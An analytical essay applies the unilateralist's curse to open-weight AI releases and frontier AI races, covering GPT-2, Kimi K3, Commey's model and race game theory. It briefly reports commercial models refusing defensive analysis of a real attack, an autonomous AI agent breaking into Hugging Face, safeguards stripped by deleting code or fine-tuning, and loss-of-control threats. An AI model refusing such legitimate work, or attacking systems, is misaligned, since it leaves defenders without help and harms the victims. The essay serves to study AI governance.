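# The Unilateralist's Curse in Debates over Open-Weight AI Models and the Frontier AI Race

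## The argument and the conditions it needs

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any member can act alone on their own judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) develops the idea for public policy in general, with examples from virology, nuclear physics and journalism. People debating artificial intelligence have since applied it to two decisions. The first is publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The second is building or deploying a much stronger model before anyone else does.

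In one of the paper's cases, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Each studies the question separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree. All twenty want what is best for the world and have made honest, careful estimates, but only the most favorable estimate affects the outcome.

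Bostrom and colleagues call it a unilateralist situation when each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative, regardless of what the others want. The initiative is the step in dispute.

### The winner's curse

The argument's structure comes from auctions. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil companies bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, and engineers at Atlantic Richfield noticed that the tracts their company won usually held less oil than it had expected. The engineers' explanation, as Thaler and Imas (2025) retell it in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, was that the company won only where it had bid highest, which meant where its geologists had been especially optimistic, so the tracts it won were not a fair sample of those it bid on.

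The winning bidder can overpay even when bidders underestimate an item's value on average. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes 48 auctions in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson offered business students jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

In both the unilateralist's curse and the winner's curse in auctions, many people estimate the same unknown quantity, and the highest estimate determines the outcome. The two problems differ only in people's goals. A bidder wants a good purchase for herself, whereas the agents Bostrom and colleagues describe want the step taken only if it is good for everyone.

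### The model

Let V∗ be the true value of the initiative to the common good, which nobody knows. Each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V∗ plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and come from a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

If V∗ is negative, an agent acts wrongly whenever its error is larger than −V∗. The probability of that is p = 1 − F(−V∗). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V∗)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

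P = 1 − F(−V∗)^N

If a harmful initiative has V∗ = −1 and agents' errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty, the number in the climate case. This risk rises even though no agent's judgment gets worse. If five agents with the same error distribution decided by majority vote, the initiative would go ahead about 3% of the time.

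By contrast, the group rarely misses out on a good initiative. If V∗ is +1, it misses out only if all five agents wrongly decide against the initiative, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the result with Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem about voting. If a group's members are right more often than not and err independently, their average judgment tends toward the truth as the group grows, while their highest judgment moves away from it. With normally distributed errors, the highest of five estimates is too high by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of twenty by about 1.9.

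The size of the harm matters here only relative to the spread of the estimates. At V∗ = −3, even a group of twenty agents takes the step less than 3% of the time, because errors that large are rare. An earlier draft, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), includes a proof that the risk approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it, in which case nobody ever acts. So for groups of realistic size, the curse is mostly a problem with steps whose overall value informed people could honestly get wrong.

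### What the argument assumes

The agents must share a concern for the common good. They may disagree about how much good or harm the initiative would do, but they are all trying to estimate the same thing. (Self-interested agents can do harm as well, though largely because their interests diverge from everyone else's, which is a different problem.)

Their errors must also be independent, since the formula multiplies probabilities. If all five agents misread the evidence in the same way, they amount to one agent and the risk falls back to 16%. Partial correlation weakens the curse but doesn't remove it. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two agents' errors, five agents take the V∗ = −1 step about 41% of the time. In a footnote to the draft, Bostrom and colleagues accept that real agents are likely to have overlapping information, and that allowing for it would make the model far more complex.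 Correlation lowers the risk, but it also makes voting less useful, because agents who share a mistake will vote for it.

The value of the initiative must not depend on who undertakes it. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, and one of the paper's own historical cases fits it poorly. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released English rabbits in Australia, expecting some hunting and little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The paper describes him as one of many people who could have done it. But *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that settlers had been bringing in rabbits since 1788, mostly domestic ones, and that these either died out or stayed where they were. Of the 62 mainland rabbits sequenced for the study, 57 belonged to a single group that had spread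 over thousands of kilometers and was traced to Austin's consignment of 24. His rabbits were partly wild, and probably better suited to the country than the earlier ones.

So one release was enough to cause the invasion, as the argument requires, but "introducing rabbits" was not a single initiative with a single value. Seventy years of mostly harmless releases would also have given Austin some reason to expect his own to be harmless.

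Finally, one actor must be able to bring about the outcome alone. The paper's clearest example is the design of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew it, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more damage than disclosure would. After that, the governments could no longer keep the design secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to tell whether the magazine was wrong.

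Irreversibility is not on this list, although many of the examples involve it. An irreversible step makes the curse worse because the first mistake can't be corrected. A reversible step still leaves a milder version of the problem. Undoing it takes resources, the damage may come before anyone notices, and agents who disagree can waste effort repeatedly taking and reversing the same step.

The argument also applies in reverse, to what is called spoiling, where one member can block a step that needs everyone's agreement. For example, any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and the group does too little. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If five members can each veto a step worth +1, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. Giving every member a veto would therefore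 replace the unilateralist's curse with spoiling.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or spoil the initiative alone, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. The principle does not forbid acting alone. They describe three ways to comply with it, and they do not think any one of them is best in all circumstances.

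The most direct remedy is to share information. If five agents pool what they know and act on their average estimate, their errors partly cancel, and the chance that they take the V∗ = −1 step drops to about 1%. But talking takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. If the initiative is to release dangerous information, briefing everyone may amount to carrying it out. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same facts.

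Agents who cannot consult each other can discount their own estimates of an action's value. Suppose a scientist is deciding whether to publish a hazardous discovery that several colleagues have also made. If one of them is going to publish anyway, her decision changes nothing. Her decision matters only if all the others hold back, and in that case her estimate is probably the highest in the group. She should therefore estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that everyone else, with evidence as good as hers, has decided against it. This estimate will be lower than her first. Careful bidders at auctions do the same. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the economist Robert Wilson showed that they bid below their best estimate of an object's value, and further below it when they are more uncertain.

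The paper gives figures for how large the discount should be, assuming that the true values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero with variance 1, that errors are as before, and that all agents use the same cut-off. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents the best cut-off is 0.54, and with four it is 1. Four agents who use that cut-off take the V∗ = −1 step about 9% of the time instead of 50%. But they also pass up a step worth +0.5 about 23% of the time, compared with about 1% if they acted on their raw estimates. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical agents all follow the best shared strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it.

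*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a problem with the scientist's reasoning. If her colleagues all reason as she does, they will stay silent whatever they privately think, so she can infer nothing from their silence and has only her own estimate to go on. The post's solution is to randomize. In its model, each agent has a simple good-or-bad impression of the paper. With fifteen agents, impressions that are right 75% of the time, and errors in either direction equally bad, an agent with a favorable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then gets out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their impression and 2% under a majority vote.

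The post also makes clear that the curse depends on agents acting on their own estimates without adjusting for their situation, a condition that informal accounts often omit. Bostrom and colleagues include it, and they doubt that people can make the adjustment.

The evidence from auctions mostly supports that doubt. Thaler describes experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a gain of $4.68. Bidders became more aggressive as the number of rivals grew, when they should have become more cautious. In a related experiment, construction managers, who bid for a living, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their trade but did not carry over. However, the LessWrong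 post cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms bid quite rationally. Both findings would make sense if people learn the discount through practice in one familiar setting. If so, there is little reason to expect it in a decision nobody has faced before.

The remaining approach relies less on people's reasoning. An agent can defer to the group while still disagreeing, which "The Unilateralist's Curse" summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic member will help. Even letting the tallest member decide would reduce the risk for five agents from 58% to 16%, although nobody would accept such a rule and it would give no protection if the tallest member had poor judgment. A majority vote works better. If the agents cannot hold one, each can consider how a vote would probably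 go and act accordingly. The paper leaves open who should have a vote and concedes that history offers many examples of people who did good by defying the majority.

Agents can also defer to existing institutions or build new ones. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines. National law can also restrain agents inside a country. Across borders it may only shift the problem from individual agents to nations, because the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the one most likely to allow it.

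Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He thought institutions already keep the curse in check in many fields. For example, he argued that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because a long series of trials will test it for dangers and one optimist cannot put it on the market. He expected the curse to matter most where the danger is a rare catastrophe, where regulation is weak, or where a technology is too new to be regulated. Rare catastrophes provide so little data that estimates of the risk vary widely, and the more they vary, the further the most optimistic estimate is likely to be from the truth. He gave future artificial intelligence, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as an example that met all of these conditions.

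## Whether the argument counts against publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights meets the conditions for the unilateralist's curse more fully than most of the historical examples do. Many developers can publish, it takes only one of them to do it, and nobody can recall the files afterward.

The software analyst firm RedMonk (2026) tracks 96 models and classes 51% of them as open in some way. Since 2023, the number of developers releasing open-weight models has grown faster than the number releasing closed ones, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Weights can also leak. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but they leaked a week later, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). So the agents in this situation include everyone who holds a copy of the weights.

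Seger and colleagues write that publication has no "undo" function. Users can remove the safeguards. For example, deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Users can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on data they choose, to restore abilities that the developer had trained out. A developer who later discovers a dangerous flaw cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which experts from 30 countries contributed, also states that nobody can roll back a published model.

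Seger and colleagues conclude that some future models will be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that private labs should not make the decision alone. They do not mention the unilateralist's curse, and most of their case would hold even if there were only one developer, because it rests on what attackers could do with the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe the mechanism of the curse, though not by name, in *Beyond the Binary*. They point out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release.

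Under the unilateralist's curse, even if every developer assesses its models honestly, the published ones will tend to be those whose developers underestimated the danger. Poor assessments make this worse because they make the estimates vary more. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's recommended evaluation practices, and most met none.

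### GPT-2 and its replications

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. The company published a paper, some of the code and a small version with 117 million parameters. It held back three larger versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared malicious uses. It released them in steps over the following months, a practice known as staged release.

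*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and reconstructs what happened next. It cites the 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues in a note, as one of several works on why AI labs need to coordinate. Staged release depended on coordination, because OpenAI could delay the spread of such models only if everyone else who could build one also held back.

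In May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model similar to OpenAI's, built to generate fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought OpenAI was wrong and that keeping such models from researchers who could build defenses was the greater danger. His team still withheld its largest model from the public, partly to avoid antagonizing colleagues who saw a risk. But it gave the weights to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a web search for their names.

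In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had given in public. Leahy took the harms more seriously after the call but still leaned toward publishing. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether AI researchers got used to respecting one another's caution before someone built a dangerous system. Leahy changed his mind at once and did not publish the model.

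This is close to what the principle of conformity asks for. Sharing information moved Leahy's estimate, but not enough to change his decision. He held back for the sake of a norm, and he did not have to believe that GPT-2 was dangerous to do so. (His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original, so little depended on his choice.)

In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, partly to show that withholding such a model was futile. In September a team at Salesforce released a slightly larger model, arguing that publication helps people build defenses and that scientists cannot control misuse through self-restraint. Neither group consulted OpenAI's policy team about its decision to publish. The Grover team also released its largest model that month, saying that similar ones were already public.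 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, and one of its staff told Shevlane that the replicas had contributed to the decision.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model, and that the computing for a replication cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000, although he and Cohen had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on failed attempts.

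When the Brown students published, OpenAI, the Grover team, Leahy and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which had trained a still larger model, were all withholding models. Their restraint delayed publication but did not prevent it. The group of potential publishers also extended beyond these few. Leahy thought most people with undergraduate training in AI could have done what he did, given the computing power. Shevlane notes that nearly 500 organizations had papers accepted at one major AI conference in 2020. If each organization able to build a model has an independent 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten such organizations and over 99% with 500.

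The cost of training therefore matters a great deal, because it limits how many organizations could publish a model with a given capability. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, which only a few organizations could afford. But the cost of matching an older model falls fast. They cite estimates that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. Only a few organizations can publish a model with a new capability at first, but the number grows as the cost falls.

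GPT-2 is weaker evidence that acting alone does harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though its research partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. The Brown students may well have judged the danger correctly, but the episode still shows that the developers most willing to publish determine when a model becomes public.

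### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

By 2026, the developers most willing to publish weights included companies close to the frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model's performance approached that of the best American models and rattled Silicon Valley.

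Some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, 77 organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open weights (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026). The letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted, compares open weights to open-source software, which American companies and government agencies have long relied on. It argues that US leadership in AI will depend more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model.

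Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop large-scale copying of models by training on their outputs, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus while defenders would need years to respond.

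Amodei's worry about attackers and defenders is separate from the curse, but testing would also weaken the curse. If tests halved the spread of five developers' errors and the errors stayed independent, the chance that at least one developer takes a step worth −1 would drop from 58% to about 11%. Tests would help less if they all missed the same danger.

A rule in one country would not bind every publisher. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it already has. He also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

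### What a release adds to what already exists

Critics of restriction reply that a release does harm only insofar as it gives people something they could not otherwise get. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept that publication is irreversible but argue that its risk must be measured against available substitutes. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement on this standard, known as marginal risk. Seger and colleagues also use it, since one factor they weigh is how likely an attacker would be to get the same knowledge without publication.

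The objection changes the value of the initiative but not the logic of the curse. Suppose a release would do 1 unit of harm if nothing like it existed, but only 0.1 units because substitutes are available. If five developers make the same errors as before, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to about 95%, because the smaller harm is harder to distinguish from zero. But the expected loss falls from 0.58 to about 0.1.

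This reply has two difficulties. First, substitutes often exist because somebody else acted alone. The Grover team justified its release in September 2019 by pointing to similar models that others had already published, and a developer who publishes today gives the next developer the same justification. Second, ten releases that each add a tenth of the harm of one large release can together do as much damage, although each looks minor compared with the one before.

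The other difficulty is that a substitute that works for one person may be useless to another. A government with skilled hackers might steal a closed model's weights, but neither a small hospital's security team nor a teenager who wants to write malware can. Critics therefore object that withholding a model may delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to hinder.

### Commey's model of who gets delayed

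Commey models that objection. He considers a lab that has already trained an AI model useful for both attack and defense, and three groups of people who might want it. "Sophisticated adversaries" can pursue substitutes through theft, independent development or a rival's release. "Distributed defenders" are the many organizations and software maintainers who protect systems. "Opportunistic adversaries" would misuse a model that was easy to get but would not go to much trouble to get one.

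If the lab withholds the model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing gives everyone access at once, so the expected capability that it adds for a group at time t is

ΔC = q · e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), the results after one year are as follows.

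| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | near 0 | near 0 | nearly 1 |

Publishing model weights helps defenders more than it helps the attackers governments tend to fear most, because those attackers would probably have found similar help elsewhere. But it helps opportunistic attackers most of all, who had no alternative.

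Commey says this does not show that release is better. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even with these rates, release adds more to sophisticated attackers than to defenders if the model is more than about 1.28 times as useful to the attackers. The overall result also depends on how much harm or protection each group produces with what it gains, and on irreversible losses.

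When Commey adds those factors, the best policy under his baseline assumptions is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent restriction and then publication under minimal restrictions. He also tests 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Publication with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the inputs. With wider ranges, publication with safeguards and permanent restriction are nearly tied, at 33.4% and 32.3%.

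A head start helps only if defenders finish deploying their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. With Commey's baseline rates, a typical defender does this about half the time with a four-month head start and about 63% of the time with a seven-month one. So a delay as long as GPT-2's could be worthwhile if the lab used it to get the model to defenders.

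Commey does not discuss the unilateralist's curse, but his model can represent it. An attacker's rate of finding substitutes is the sum of the rates for each route, and releases by other developers are among those routes. If ten developers would each publish a comparable model at a rate of 0.1 a year, their releases alone give attackers a rate of 1 a year, slightly above his baseline. Each additional developer willing to publish shortens the delay that the others can achieve by withholding their models.

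One case supports the concern about defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on the company's own machines. Commey cautions that this is one incident and that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. He also notes that emergency responders could have a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing its weights.

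### Power, and the cost of holding back

Withholding weights has another drawback, which the basic model of the curse leaves out because it gives inaction a value of zero. If only a few companies control the most capable models, they gain economic and political power that nobody elected them to hold. Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque, who defended Stability AI's decision to publish Stable Diffusion as an alternative to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world." Someone who takes this concern seriously should count avoiding that concentration of power as a benefit of release, and may conclude that a release that looks harmful on security grounds is good overall. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the related argument that rules penalizing open-weight models would favor closed ones in the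 United States and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

One of Commey's inputs is the expected loss from keeping a model under central control, for example through political capture or a breach at the provider. In his results, permanent restriction was the best policy in 25.8% of combinations of inputs when that loss was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7% when it was in the highest quarter.

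Seger and colleagues accept the concern about concentrated power but doubt that publishing weights does enough to address it. Open weights let many people adapt a model, but few can afford to train the next one, and the original developer can absorb the improvements that others make. A company that publishes a powerful model to spread power is also making an irreversible choice for everyone else. Seger and colleagues consider the decision to publish consequential and say that private labs should probably share it with others.

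### First releases and later ones

Most of this disagreement narrows when the question is about a particular release. The curse matters more for the first published model with a dangerous capability than for later ones, because at that point few people have a substitute and one developer's mistake can change what attackers are able to do.

It is hard to tell which release is the first to cross a threshold, because AI research mostly advances in small steps. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. GPT-2 was an unusually clear case, since text of that quality was only just becoming possible, but even then critics mocked OpenAI for treating a small gain on a standard test as a danger.

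The answer also depends on who would use the substitute. For an attacker, a closed model that refuses dangerous requests and whose provider monitors users is a poor substitute for an open-weight one, so the first open-weight version can matter even when closed models have had the capability for months. Attackers also need the hardware to run a model they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for Kimi K3, which puts it beyond most opportunistic attackers. For them, the release that matters may be a smaller model that someone later derives from it.

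## Whether the argument fits a lab that races ahead

A frontier lab can also act alone without publishing anything, by training or deploying a model much stronger than anyone else's. Several labs may be able to do this at about the same time. If such a model escaped human control, the harm would reach everyone, including the labs that held back. The lab that most underestimates the danger would go first, like the one optimistic nation in the climate example.

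In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the curse by name to AI development, where the least cautious actor determines the outcome. They focus on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. They take seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors and one country quickly gains a large lead. Such a jump would leave little experience for judging the next step, so honest estimates of the danger could differ widely, as they already do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control.

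But the unilateralist's curse explains a lab's incautious behavior only when the lab underestimates the danger. A lab can also see the danger and accept it because it expects to gain.

### Private gain and fear of rivals

Unlike the agents Bostrom and colleagues describe, labs and states also want revenue, influence and security for themselves, and they fear what a rival would do with a lead. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a 2025 forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work), describes a situation where everyone might privately agree that racing is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution "while others surge ahead." In that situation, a race could happen even if no lab was too optimistic about the danger.

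The post also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Someone who gives that estimate and keeps building is aware of the risk. He may think the benefits are worth it, or that his rivals would do worse.

A hypothetical example separates the two problems. Five altruistic labs each consider a launch worth −1 to the world, with errors as before. At least one lab launches 58% of the time. If each lab also counts a private gain of 1 from launching, it goes ahead whenever its error is above zero, which is half the time. The chance that at least one lab launches then rises to 97%.

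Better judgment helps only the altruists. Halving the labs' errors cuts the chance of a launch to 11% for altruists but leaves it at 97% for racers. With a private gain of 1.5, perfect knowledge would make a launch certain, because every lab would know that it would benefit by its own measure. Discounting estimates doesn't help either, since a lab can correct for its optimism and still launch.

An enforceable agreement would work better. Suppose only one lab can collect the gain of 1.5, and all five have an equal chance at it. Each lab can then expect to gain 0.3 from the race and lose 1, so all five would vote for a binding ban. If nobody enforced the ban, each lab would be tempted to break it.

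Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives a formal model of such a race. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Loose restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits every player. The least restricted technology alone determines the risk. If no catastrophe happens, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

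x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)

where x_i is how loose its restrictions are and α is how much a technical advantage counts. With α = 3, a player whose technology is 10% stronger beats a single rival about 57% of the time. With α = 30, it wins about 95% of the time.

A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens them. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the player who values winning most determines how loose it must be. This resembles the unilateralist's curse because one extreme member decides for all. But Polborn's players agree on the odds of catastrophe, and the decisive player is the one who most wants to win. The others copy that player, whereas the altruists in the curse would have held back.

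Adding players also has the opposite effect. The table compares the altruists' chance of a wrongful launch with the chance of catastrophe in Polborn's numerical example. In that example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and players settle on the safest equilibrium available.

| Number of labs | Curse: at least one wrongful launch | Race, α = 3 | Race, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
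| 2 | 29% | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 58% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 82% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 1.4% | 12% |

The percentages measure different events, so only the trends are comparable. In Polborn's model, a lone developer would take no risk, and two rivals are the worst case because a small advantage is most likely to decide the contest when there is only one opponent.

This result depends on how the model represents competition. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms raises the risk. Each firm spends a larger share on speed as others enter, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Recommending either fewer labs or more based on one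 model would therefore be rash.

The models also differ on whether fear of a catastrophe restrains the players. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy. A player suffers equally whether it or its rival causes the catastrophe, so the loss cancels out of the comparison. A lab is in this situation if it believes its rival will run the full risk anyway. In Polborn's model, which fits a lab whose own choice sets the level of risk, a player that loosens its restrictions adds to the danger. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe then lowers the two-player risk at α = 30 from 42% to about 27%.

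Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* compares the expected harm from a catastrophe with what a state could expect from the race, and similarly concludes that two states with nearly equal capabilities both do better by pausing.

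Polborn's model is consistent with the claim that both sides would gain from restraint. Two evenly matched rivals each win half the time at any shared level of restriction, so both would prefer a safe one. But either can gain an edge if it alone loosens its restrictions. Whether mutual restraint lasts depends on whether each state can detect a breach and respond before the edge becomes decisive.

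### How the two problems combine

Few labs are purely altruistic or purely selfish. If each of the five labs counts a private gain of 0.5, at least one launches 84% of the time. Either halving their errors or removing the private gain lowers that to 58%, and doing both lowers it to 11%. In a case like this, the remedy is to improve both the labs' incentives and their judgment.

A lab that expects to gain from racing may be wrong. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that whoever wins a hasty race faces the same risk of losing control as everyone else, so winning could leave them worse off. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because advocates underestimate the dangers and exaggerate what the winner would get. If they are right, the actors who race are misjudging their own prospects, and the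 most optimistic one will tend to move first. The unilateralist's curse would then apply after all, because of errors about self-interest.

Rivalry also makes one lab's mistake more harmful. A racing lab tends to count only the risk it adds to the risk its rivals already create. When an optimistic lab launches a model with weak safeguards, it raises that existing risk, and labs that see the danger more clearly may then tolerate a small further increase.

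The wartime atomic bomb had elements of both problems. As Polborn recounts, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe was convinced it would not, while Enrico Fermi joked that the chance was about 10%. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Fear of a German bomb gave the Americans a reason to accept some risk, but they had to rely on an estimate whose precision Polborn calls "pure fantasy."

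### The lab that thinks itself safer

In the basic model, a launch has the same value whoever carries it out. A lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals believes a launch is better in its own hands, and if the lab is right, holding back could be the harmful choice.

Suppose a launch by the careful lab would do 0.2 units of harm to the world and a launch by its rival would do 1 unit. If launching first would stop the rival, the careful lab does less expected harm by launching whenever the rival is more than 20% likely to launch if the careful lab holds back. This calculation doesn't include private gain, so an altruist could accept that the launch is harmful and still think it the best option available.

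In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that safety takes money and time, whether for monitoring or for delay, and that a lab can spare them only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused, he argues, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

But a lab's belief that it is more careful than the others is also an estimate, and the same selection applies to it. If each of five labs believes it is the safest, at least four of them are wrong. The lab most willing to race on these grounds is the one most confident in its own safety, which may not be the one with the best safeguards. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that some people want the status of reaching superintelligence first and then persuade themselves that they must do so because they would do it most safely. A lab cannot easily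 rule this out by examining its own motives, so outside evidence about its safeguards would be more reliable than its confidence.

The rival's probability of launching can also change because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, an actor's own racing affects how likely its adversary is to race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American racing might create the competitor that was supposed to justify it. In the example, if a careful lab raises its rival's chance of launching from 10% to 50%, it has caused most of the danger it cites as a reason to race.

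### The dispute over unilateral pauses

In autumn 2026, a public dispute arose over the claim that a safer lab should lead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, published "Against SURA," which criticized a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness." *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect others to continue, and worried employees should quit. The arguments described here concern two premises of the unilateralist's curse, that one actor's decision settles the outcome and that it doesn't matter who acts, though the curse isn't named in any of them.

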